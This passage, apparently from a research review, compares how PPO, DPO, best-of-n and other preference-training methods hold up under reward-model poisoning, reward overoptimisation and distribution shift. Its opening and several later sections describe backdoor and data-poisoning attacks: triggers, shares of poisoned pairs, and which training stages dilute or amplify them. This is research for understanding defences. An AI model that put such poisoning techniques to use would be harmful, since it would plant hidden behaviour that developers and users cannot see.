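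Most of the evidence for this reply comes from tests of the reward model, before PPO begins. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that a 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked correctly when the prompts contained the trigger. A lower percentage means a more successful attack. The clean model scored 73.3%.

| Share poisoned | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5 | 49.1 |
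| 1% | 42.3 | 43.7 |
| 3% | 38.2 | 29.0 |
| 4% | 30.4 | 29.1 |
| 5% | 28.2 | 28.1 |

Selection strengthened the attack noticeably only at 3%, and weakened it at 0.5%. But random poisoning had already broken the reward model at 0.5%, so selection had less to add. In the DPO experiments, random poisoning at 0.5% had no visible effect on the answers, so selection had a lot of room to strengthen the attack.

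The two studies also measured different things. The reward model's accuracy describes how it ranks existing responses, while the DPO scores describe answers the policy wrote. DPO's implicit reward might also rank triggered pairs backwards after 0.5% random poisoning, long before the answers change. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers some support for this. It trained models with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues, with 10% of pairs poisoned so that prompts about AI would elicit negative opinions of AI. The results suggest that the preference learned from the poisoned pairs carried over only partly to the models' answers to new prompts, so a gap between ranking and writing is not limited to PPO.

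PPO could still plausibly resist small attacks because the attacker controls prompts and labels, but not the responses that the policy samples during reinforcement learning. To learn the backdoor, the policy must encounter the trigger, happen to produce a harmful answer and receive a high reward for it. This happens rarely if only 0.5% of prompts contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr also assume that the developer reuses the poisoned prompts for PPO. Using fresh prompts would remove the trigger from that stage, an option that DPO lacks because it has no separate reinforcement learning stage.

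None of this shows whether selection helps against a complete PPO pipeline. Rando and Tramèr did run PPO on selected pairs at a 3% poisoning rate, but they plot the result without discussing it. A direct test would start PPO and DPO from the same SFT model and the same clean data, then poison 0.5, 1, 2 and 4% of the pairs, once at random and once by selection. Pathmanathan and colleagues found almost no overlap between the most influential pairs for Llama 2 and those for the other two models, so a set selected for DPO could fail against a reward model simply because it was selected for a different model. The experimenter would therefore need to select pairs separately for the reward model and for DPO, and try each selection on both pipelines.

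The experiment should measure how much extra harm comes from selecting which pairs to poison under DPO, then subtract the same figure for PPO. Both figures should be measured in the final answers, over several training runs and at similar distances from the reference policy. If the difference stayed clearly above zero, even when each pipeline was trained on the pairs selected for it, DPO would have a weakness that PPO lacks. Adding best-of-n with the same reward models would show how much of any protection comes from reinforcement learning. The experimenter should also record how both pipelines rank triggered pairs, to tell whether a pipeline failed to learn the backdoor or learned it but didn't express it.

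Poisoning is much less efficient without a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip about 25% of the labels in DPO's training data, choosing which ones to flip, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. The corrupted labels then contradict clean labels on similar prompts, much as ordinary label noise does.

### How many false pairs each pipeline tolerates

A theoretical comparison suggests the opposite of the headline claim. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study how few invented pairs an attacker can add to N clean ones and still make training produce a policy of the attacker's choice. They assume that the reward is linear in a set of features of the prompt and response, as are the policy's log probabilities, apart from normalisation. A penalty of strength λ keeps the reward model's parameters near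 zero and DPO's parameters near those of the reference policy.

Let D be the distance between the parameters of the target policy and those of the reference, and let W be the length of a reward parameter vector that would make RLHF produce the target. Leaving out rounding and a small tolerance for near misses, the attacker needs

at least λD²/0.28 − N pairs against DPO

at most (λW² + 2NW)/0.28 pairs against RLHF

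The constant 0.28 is the largest value of x/(1 + e^x), which limits how much a single pair can contribute. Dividing the DPO expression by the RLHF one gives a lower limit on the ratio of pairs needed to attack DPO to pairs needed to attack RLHF. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target gets further from the reference.

When there is no clean data and the reward model and policy use the same features, DPO's advantage over RLHF comes entirely from a stronger penalty. In this case W equals βD, so poisoning DPO requires at least λD²/0.28 pairs, and poisoning RLHF requires at most β² times that number. With β = 0.1, the bounds differ by a factor of a hundred. DPO's loss, written in terms of its implicit reward, is the reward model's loss with λ replaced by λ/β², so the same λ gives DPO a penalty a hundred times as strong on the same scale. If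 the developer multiplies DPO's λ by β², the two pipelines learn the same policy from the same pairs, clean or poisoned, and therefore tolerate the same number of false pairs.

Clean data make the bounds much weaker. With the 42,537 pairs from the earlier experiments, λ = 1 and β = 0.1, D must exceed about 8,600 before the theorem guarantees that DPO needs more false pairs than RLHF. That distance is very large, given that no feature vector in the model is longer than 1. At smaller distances the theorem doesn't rank the two methods.

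Another difference is that the attacker in the theorem can invent a pair with any desired difference in features, whereas the experiments flip labels on existing responses. Nika and colleagues leave label flipping and nonlinear models to future work, so their result neither confirms nor refutes the claim about 0.5% and 4%.

### Other offline losses

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the choice of offline loss also affects resistance to poisoning. It compared five losses on Llama-2-7B, using Anthropic's dialogues and a trigger tied to worse answers. SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference policy. In the table, attack success is the drop in a reward model's score on triggered prompts, compared with a model trained with the same loss on clean data. The last column is the change in score on ordinary prompts, in either direction. Both are averages over helpfulness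 and harmlessness, in points out of 100.

| Loss | Attack success | Change without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SLiC | 28.4 | 4.6 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 11.6 |

IPO suffered the smallest drop, which Fu and colleagues attribute partly to less overfitting. But poisoning changed its behaviour on ordinary prompts the most, including a 21-point shift in helpfulness, so IPO may have learned the attack as a change less specific to the trigger instead of resisting it. rDPO's corrected loss gave little protection, although it had removed most of the damage from random flips on Golden HH. The correction assumes that flips are unrelated to content, and here the trigger marks exactly which labels are wrong.

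The best and worst losses differ by seven points. In a similar attack on another dataset, average success ranged from 17 to 29 points among models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. The choice of base model can therefore matter more than the choice of loss, which is another reason not to compare a PPO threshold from one study with a DPO threshold from another.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share of the preference data from 0.01% to 5% in an attack that made models mention a particular name. The name's frequency rose roughly exponentially with the share. Such a curve has no natural threshold, so the minimum share needed for the attack depends on how many mentions count as success.

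### Best-of-n and best-of-n cloning

Reinforcement learning diluted the backdoor in the PPO study, but repeated selection can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added preference pairs that favoured answers mentioning a chosen company or group positively or negatively. Their "Best-of-N" method is best-of-n cloning, with 32 answers per prompt and three rounds of training.

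On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, the added pairs made up 4.6% of the data. The poisoned reward model scored the planted kind of answer above the original chosen response 87.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for a clean model. On a larger set of Reddit answers, where the added pairs made up 1% of the data, the rate rose from 64.7% to 89.8%. One round of cloning then doubled the frequency of planted answers in most experiments, and further rounds usually raised it again.

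Unlike the attack on PPO, this one needed no trigger, so an answer to any prompt could earn the false reward. As in the PPO study, the SFT data included poisoned answers, so the model could already produce some before the first round. If 2% of its answers were poisoned, 32 samples would have a 48% chance of including at least one, which a fully poisoned reward model would select. Best-of-n at inference would also return a poisoned answer 48% of the time, but that rate wouldn't rise because the model doesn't change. Cloning trains the model to produce such answers more often, so the next round has more of them to choose from.

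Best-of-n at inference could still be more vulnerable than PPO to a small backdoor, because the poisoned reward model directly determines which answer is returned. At 0.5% random poisoning, Rando and Tramèr's reward model already preferred the worse response in 57.5% of triggered pairs, while their PPO policies remained safe. Best-of-n with that reward model would favour harmful answers whenever the trigger appeared, provided the sampling model produced any. A well-behaved sampling model would rarely produce a harmful answer, but a larger n would make it more likely that the samples included one.

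Baumgärtner and colleagues found that using different data for SFT and for the reward model weakened their attack. Developers can easily use this defence with methods that train a separate reward model. With DPO, they can keep poisoned answers out of the SFT data, but the poisoned pairs still train the policy directly.

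## Experiments that optimise harder against an imperfect reward

A reward model trained on honest labels still makes mistakes, and they matter more as a method optimises harder against it. Measuring the damage directly would require people to judge thousands of answers at every stage of optimisation, which few experimenters can afford. Experiments usually use the gold-reward design instead, in which a large reward model replaces the human annotators. The policy writes pairs of answers, the large model labels the better one in each pair, and smaller proxy reward models are trained on these labels. A method then optimises against one of the proxies, and the large model scores the resulting answers.

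In this design the experimenter knows the true reward exactly, so any gap between proxy and gold reward comes from what the proxy failed to learn. The design leaves out the gap between the gold model and what people want. It may also understate the problem, because two reward models built in similar ways can share mistakes, and comparing the proxy with the gold model can't reveal those.

### How best-of-n and PPO rise and fall

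*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design and applied it to best-of-n and PPO. The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters and the gold model had 6 billion. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on 90,000 comparisons. PPO ran without a KL penalty, so the policy kept moving away from the reference throughout training. Best-of-n used values of n up to 60,000.

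With both methods the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the reference policy's average reward to zero, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial rate of improvement and β how quickly the improvement wears off. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Both α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite.

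By these formulas, best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses all its gain at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses all its gain at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning therefore declines more slowly relative to where it peaks.

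A larger proxy delayed the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy size and β shrank as the proxy grew, so the peak came later and was higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size ranked answers little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one pass, but using four times as many different comparisons did improve results.

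Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from better answers, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. A comparison of only two policy sizes is weak evidence about much larger models.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward can't explain the fall.

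The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave erratically. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a passage about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, the highest of all.

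At a given KL divergence, PPO policies trained with a KL penalty had a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds, a KL penalty protects PPO only by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues also used the reinforcement learning formula to estimate how much fresh labels would raise the gold reward. Suppose a developer splits training into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on the current policy's answers before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward increases by βd log k. They did not test this prediction and expect it to fail once the stages become very short.

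### The ranking depends on what is held equal

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold reward and to begin overoptimising. Best-of-n only selects among the reference policy's answers, so its KL divergence grows roughly as log n. Each PPO step updates the policy produced by the previous one, and without a penalty, PPO's KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. Some of this increase may have no effect on quality. For example, if a policy begins to prefer one of two equally good opening phrases, its KL divergence rises while the proxy and gold rewards stay the same.

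The table shows how this affects a comparison at equal KL divergence. It uses the two fitted formulas with invented coefficients, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n and α = 0.4 and β = 0.13 for reinforcement learning.

| KL from the reference (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.80 (peak) | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 64 | out of reach | 1.04 (peak) |

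At 4 nats best-of-n looks better, and at 9 nats reinforcement learning does.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a good measure of optimisation within one method but should not be used to compare different ones. They also plotted gold reward against proxy reward, and the two methods then looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at a higher level. Their experiments thus support three different answers to the question of which method is more robust:

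| Held equal | What the comparison measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | true improvement per nat of movement | best-of-n improves faster and declines sooner |
| Proxy reward | how much of the apparent improvement is real | similar, with best-of-n ahead at first |
| Each method stopped at its own peak | the best achievable answers | PPO does better |

The right comparison depends on what the developer can observe. A developer who sees only the proxy reward and stops at a chosen score needs to compare methods at the same proxy reward. Stopping at peak quality requires an independent measure of quality, such as regular human evaluation during training. Without one, PPO's higher peak is of little use, because the developer can't tell when the policy has passed it. Methods that have no separate reward model can't be matched by proxy reward, which is one reason studies of DPO usually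 use KL divergence instead.

### The same noisy labels for PPO and best-of-n

The labels in those experiments contained no noise, because the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. Coste and colleagues repeated the design in 2023 with open models and flipped 25% of the labels at random. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their gold model 7 billion and their proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. They trained the proxies on answers to about 46,000 instructions.

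With clean labels, overoptimisation in best-of-n was difficult to observe even at n = 12,500, but it became visible when 25% of the labels were flipped. True reward peaked at a smaller n with the noisy labels, so a developer with noisier labels has to stop sampling sooner. PPO moved much further from the reference policy and overoptimised both with and without the added noise.

The KL scales for PPO and best-of-n differ partly because Coste and colleagues estimated PPO's KL as half the average squared log ratio between the two policies. This estimate is accurate when the policies are close but too high when they are far apart. If every answer had a log ratio of 10, the true KL would be 10 nats and the estimate would be 50. If the log ratios cover whole answers, an estimate of 150 means a true KL of at most about 17 nats. Best-of-n would still need around 90 million samples per prompt to reach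 17 nats, which is impractical.

The experiment's main purpose was to test reward-model ensembles. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of each proxy on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the copies' scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, which is called uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

Suppose four of the five copies give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth wrongly gives it 6. The answer's mean score is 2, its lowest score is 1, and its uncertainty-weighted score, the mean minus half the variance, is 0. An answer that all five copies score at 1.5 ranks below it on the mean but above it under the other two rules. This protection depends on the copies making different mistakes. If all five have learned the same wrong pattern from the same labels, their scores will agree and none of the rules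 will help.

With best-of-n and the 44-million-parameter proxies, the lowest-score and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation, with or without flipped labels. The mean overoptimised when labels were noisy. For PPO without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to these rules prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold reward.

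The table gives the percentage of comparisons, judged by gold score, in which the uncertainty-weighted ensemble beat a single reward model used with the same method.

| Proxy size and labels | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million, clean | 57.2 | 60.2 |
| 44 million, 25% flipped | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| 7 million, 25% flipped | 61.3 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion, 25% flipped | 73.8 | 63.1 |

These figures show how much an ensemble improves each method, not which method gives better answers. Percentage gains in gold reward can exaggerate how much more ensembles help under noise. For best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, but the win rate rose by only one point. Noise lowers the single model's gold reward, so the same absolute improvement is a larger percentage of it. For example, an increase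 of 0.3 is 30% of 1.0 but 75% of 0.4.

PPO and best-of-n also failed in different ways. When asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, PPO with a single reward model named the correct one, then repeated for a whole paragraph that it was a major hub. Best-of-n gave one short, garbled sentence about a flight from San Francisco. PPO had evidently learned that longer answers earned more reward, and it could produce answers much longer than the reference policy's. Best-of-n can only choose among answers sampled from the reference policy, which limits this kind of failure, but it can still choose a bad one.

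A proxy's performance on held-out labels did not predict which runs would fail. Among the clean-label proxies, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. In a further test, Coste and colleagues flipped 35% of the labels, and ensembles again outperformed single reward models under both methods.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC without a reward model

DPO trains no separate proxy reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), some of whom had introduced DPO a year earlier, tested whether overoptimisation still occurs. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with those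 in the dataset.

With all three losses, the win rate followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as the KL divergence grew. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass over the data, and further training made the summaries worse. Overoptimisation here doesn't require repeated passes over the same labels, so memorisation, which may explain DPO's sensitivity to label flips, can't be the whole cause.

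DPO and SLiC performed similarly, while IPO was less prone to overoptimisation. For the same β, IPO also generally ended at a lower KL divergence, so part of its advantage is that its policy changed less in training. IPO is also the only one of the three losses that narrows a margin once it exceeds the target. In the versions tested, SLiC had the same target as IPO, a log ratio gap of 1/β, but behaved like DPO, so narrowing margins that exceed the target may matter more than having a target.

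The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than the 6.9-billion-parameter model under the same β and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The larger model was less affected, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. KL divergence was also better controlled in those IPO runs, so they provide less evidence about how IPO behaves at the KL divergences where DPO fails.

Matching by KL therefore makes IPO's advantage look smaller than matching by β does. KL is a fairer basis for comparing these three methods than for comparing PPO with best-of-n, because all three update the same kind of policy on the same fixed pairs. It still doesn't measure how much of the policy's movement was useful. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) also plots win rate against KL for a version of DPO that adjusts β for each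 pair. The method estimates how the policy would rank the pair under slightly larger and smaller values of β, and chooses the value that separates the two responses better. The paper reports a more efficient trade-off between KL and win rate than a method that periodically replaces the reference policy.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether a developer could detect the decline from the implicit reward. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking held-out pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Kong and colleagues' label-flip figures for the offline losses appear to measure this kind of accuracy, so they are a poor guide to answer quality.

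Length explains only part of the decline. Smaller models, and models under tighter KL constraints, relied more on length in their implicit rewards. A DPO loss that penalises length changed the relation between KL and win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell.

Unlike PPO, DPO samples no answers during training, so its decline must have a different cause. Rafailov and colleagues point to poor coverage, because the dataset places almost no constraint on responses it doesn't contain. They trained a small network to choose paths through a tree, using three example paths and a single preference pair. All three losses moved substantial probability onto paths outside the data. In this toy case, DPO training did produce the kind of policy that Gopalan and colleagues had doubted it would produce in practice, although the DPO results varied considerably between runs.

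These curves resemble those of Gao and colleagues in shape, but their heights and positions are not comparable. Gao and colleagues scored outputs with the same gold model that had labelled the training pairs. In the DPO experiments, people labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the summaries, so some of the decline could reflect differences between human and GPT-4 preferences. The two sets of experiments also used different tasks. Finally, Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size separately from the policy's, which is impossible in DPO because the policy is also the reward model.

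The fitted formulas don't show that DPO overoptimises in the way PPO does either. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula, with win rate in place of gold reward, had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well, and Gao and colleagues found that form for best-of-n. Still, the data show that overoptimisation persists without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogues with DPO and SLiC.

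### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes such a rule and tests it on much newer models. Its theory treats optimisation as choosing among possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

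The best of m such answers exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log m). A policy that stays within K nats of the reference can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K answers, which limits its gain to σ√(2K). The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels contain no information about any others. If a share p of the answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in gold reward is at most

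σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons and a suitable proxy can achieve a gain of the same order. The KL budget should then grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies raising the budget by only about 0.7 nats.

The formula predicts that the gain will level off rather than fall. In the proof, an answer's proxy score is its expected gold reward given the labels, so optimising harder against that score never lowers the expected gold reward. Ordinary reward models lack this property, which is why the curves of Gao and colleagues turn downwards.

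Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, always with 300 per prompt. They then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any strength of optimisation. They fitted a straight line to these peaks as a function of √(log M). The table gives the R² of each fit, where 1 is perfect.

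| Proxy size | Best-of-n, clean labels | Tilting, clean labels | Best-of-n, noisy labels | Tilting, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | 0.972 | 0.970 | not tested | not tested |

The abstract's range of 97 to 99% applies only to clean labels. With noisy labels the fits are still good but support the exact formula less clearly. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, a line in log M fitted slightly better than one in √(log M) (R² of 0.954 against 0.949), though the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments rule out much faster growth. With the smallest proxy, clean labels and best-of-n, R² was only 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M.

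Slow growth matters in practice because increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a factor of 500, raises √(log M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues took the best result at each dataset size, so they tested how the peak depends on M but not the complete formula, in which K and M limit the gain together.

A high R² under noise also doesn't mean that the noise was harmless. R² measures how closely the points follow a line, and noise could lower the whole line without changing R². The noise was milder than the share of changed labels suggests. Aouad and colleagues drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels, compared with 25% in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. But under this model, pairs with a gold reward gap of 3 receive the wrong label only 5% of the time, so most of the errors concern answers of similar quality, whereas uniform flips affect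 clear and close cases equally.

The agreement between best-of-n and tilting is similarly limited evidence about PPO. Tilting weights each of the 8,192 sampled answers by e^(score/β), as in the formula for the ideal PPO policy, but it doesn't train a policy. It can't create the long, repetitive answers that PPO learned to write in the 2023 experiments, and with 8,192 samples it can't move more than about 9 nats from the reference. Both methods select from the same answers, so similar results are unsurprising. The differences that Gao and colleagues found between best-of-n and actual PPO training remain untested at this scale.

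### When the gold reward is a correct answer

In all of these experiments, a model gave the final verdict, so some of the decline may be due to the judge's errors. School mathematics avoids this problem because the experimenter can check each answer. Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of such problems, using a general-purpose reward model and several reference policies. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising.

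They also ran InferenceTimePessimism, their alternative to best-of-n, with the same reward model and reference policies. Its accuracy did not fall as n increased, and the reward model's score stopped rising beyond a point that depended on the regularisation setting. The two methods differed in the same way on other tasks, and in several cases InferenceTimePessimism also beat best-of-n when n was not tuned.

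## Experiments that change the test distribution

Most of the experiments so far tested models on the kinds of prompt they had seen in training. In use, the prompts change, and a model trained on Reddit posts may have to summarise news articles. This change, called prompt shift, arises after training and affects every method.

Response shift already occurs during training. Preference pairs often contain answers written by people or other models, which can differ greatly from what the model being trained would write. Offline methods learn only from these recorded answers, while PPO's reward model learns from them and must then score new ones.

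### New prompts for PPO and best-of-n

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) compared SFT, PPO and best-of-16 using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In the summarisation task, PPO started from the same SFT model that best-of-16 sampled from, and both used the same reward model. The training data were about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries for Reddit posts and for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

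Best-of-16 did best on both Reddit text and news, followed by PPO and then SFT. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. With the older OPT models, the order was the same at the largest size, and it stayed the same out of distribution for three different splits of the Reddit data.

The second task was instruction following, using models that another group had trained. PPO beat best-of-16 on every test set. On AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions from various public datasets, performance fell by about the same amount for all three methods. On a harder set, in which each prompt contained several steps that often built on one another, it fell much less for PPO than for SFT. Kirk and colleagues suggest that PPO's advantage over SFT may grow with the size of the shift. The evidence for this comes mainly from one test set, and they did not investigate why the ranking of PPO and best-of-16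 reversed between the two tasks.

The conclusion also depends on the measure. Losses on AlpacaEval did not differ between the methods, but in direct comparisons with SFT, PPO and best-of-16 both had win rates about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions.

The results may also depend on the judge. On 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred PPO's summaries to the reference in 24% of cases and SFT's in 8%, while human judges preferred each model's summaries in 30%. The sample is too small to overturn the ranking, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on small differences in the news results.

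### When the reward model has to extrapolate

Best-of-n uses the reward model on every new prompt, so the reward model and the sampling model must both generalise. The table shows how often best-of-2 returns a good answer, depending on how often the sampling model produces one and how often the reward model scores the good answer higher when the other is bad. It assumes that every answer is either good or bad, and that the choice between two good or two bad answers is random.

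| Good answers from the sampling model | Reward model 75.8% accurate | 71.6% accurate | 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.9% | 60.8% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 40.8% | 39.1% | 30.0% |

Kirk and colleagues measured the first two accuracies by testing their reward model on pairs of Reddit summaries and pairs of news summaries. Human annotators also agree less often about the news pairs (about 66% of the time, compared with 70% for Reddit), so part of the drop in accuracy may come from labels that are harder to predict. The performance of SFT and best-of-16 fell by the same amount on news, so Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model generalised almost perfectly and that the whole performance loss came from the sampling model.

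The evidence fits this explanation but does not prove it. In the table, a four-point fall in reward accuracy leads to a loss of only about two points, which could easily go unnoticed beside the effect of a weaker sampling model. The accuracy figures also come from an existing set of pairs, not from the 16 samples that best-of-n chose among. On a shift that the reward model handles badly, best-of-n could lose all its advantage, and a reward model that was right less than half the time would make its answers worse than a single sample.

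PPO uses the reward model only during training. If a policy was trained only on Reddit posts, the reward model's errors on news articles do not directly harm it, although what the policy learned from the reward model's errors on Reddit may carry over. If a developer then adapts the policy by running PPO on news articles without collecting new preference labels, the reward model must extrapolate to the new prompts during training, and PPO will optimise against any errors it makes there.

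### The cost in diversity

PPO's answers were better but less varied. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts and measured how much they differed. PPO's summaries of the same post were much more alike than SFT's in both wording and meaning. They contradicted one another about as often as SFT's did.

Summaries of different posts were also more alike under PPO, though the difference was smaller. On this measure, best-of-16 was about as diverse as SFT, or more so, in wording and meaning, so using a reward model can't by itself explain PPO's loss of diversity. A stronger KL penalty didn't restore that diversity, and it lowered both summary quality and the diversity of summaries of the same post.

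This loss of diversity matters for robustness if a developer plans to apply best-of-n to the PPO policy. When the samples are nearly identical, best-of-n gains little even with a perfect reward model. Kirk and colleagues suggest SFT models for such uses.

### DPO and online methods across domains

The 2023 study did not include DPO. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compare DPO with PPO, GRPO and two other offline methods on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They test three shifts: from Reddit posts to news summaries, from engineering to cooking questions, and from cybercrime to violence prompts. For the first two, GPT-5-nano judges how often each model's answer beats a human-written one.

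With Llama, DPO's large summarisation improvement on Reddit barely carried over to news. When both SFT and preference training used only Reddit data, DPO won 85.2% of comparisons on Reddit but 38.3% on news, where SFT alone won 36.1%. GRPO fell from 62.6% on Reddit to 58.8% on news, while PPO did 15.4 points better on news than on Reddit.

This pattern did not hold for OLMo. The difference between Reddit and news was 1.0 point for DPO, 6.5 for PPO and 8.3 for GRPO. DPO's small drop does not indicate robustness, because DPO won only 41.1% of comparisons on Reddit, slightly less than SFT alone.

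The order changes again when the SFT data include news articles as well as Reddit posts. The preference pairs in the next table still came only from Reddit.

| Model | Method | Reddit | News | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 87.7% | 68.5% | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PPO | 62.5% | 58.1% | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 67.9% | 60.7% | 7.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | DPO | 87.8% | 66.9% | 20.9 |
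| OLMo-3-7B | PPO | 46.3% | 42.9% | 3.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | GRPO | 72.5% | 55.9% | 16.6 |

On both models, DPO had the largest drop and also the highest score on news. PPO was the most robust, as measured by the size of the drop, but a developer who needed news summaries would have done better with DPO.

The SFT data mattered more than the choice of method. With Llama, adding news articles to the SFT data raised DPO's news score by 30 points. Skipping SFT also helped, giving a news score of 58.1%, so SFT on Reddit alone had evidently left the model too specialised for DPO to generalise well.

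The preference methods differed little on the smaller shift from engineering to cooking. SFT on engineering questions gave OLMo a 64.4% win rate on cooking questions. Adding preference training on engineering questions lowered this to 56.7% with DPO, and to 58.2% and 58.3% with the online methods, PPO and GRPO.

The safety test shows that a method can look stable because it has learned little. After SFT on both kinds of prompt and then PPO, OLMo gave safe answers to 49.5% of the prompts about violence, compared with 48.2% for the base model, which had no SFT or preference training.

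Karouzos and colleagues also created preference pairs for the new domain, using a larger model's answer to each prompt as the chosen response and the dataset's original answer as the rejected one. With Llama, the news scores rose to 78.5% for DPO and 80.2% for GRPO, but SFT on the larger model's answers alone reached 83.4%. The evaluation probably overstates the benefit of this approach, because it counts how often a model beats the original answers, and the new pairs train the model to do that. The gains also came with a sharp drop in the variety of answers.

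*StatLLaMA* (2026), which adapts a model to statistics problems, reports less favourable results for online training. It found that GRPO brought unstable gains and often damaged general abilities, while DPO preserved or restored general reasoning. However, this difference may be due to the starting model, because the two methods started from different sets of SFT models and the best DPO result came from a later SFT version than those used for GRPO.

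### Preference pairs that don't resemble the model's own answers

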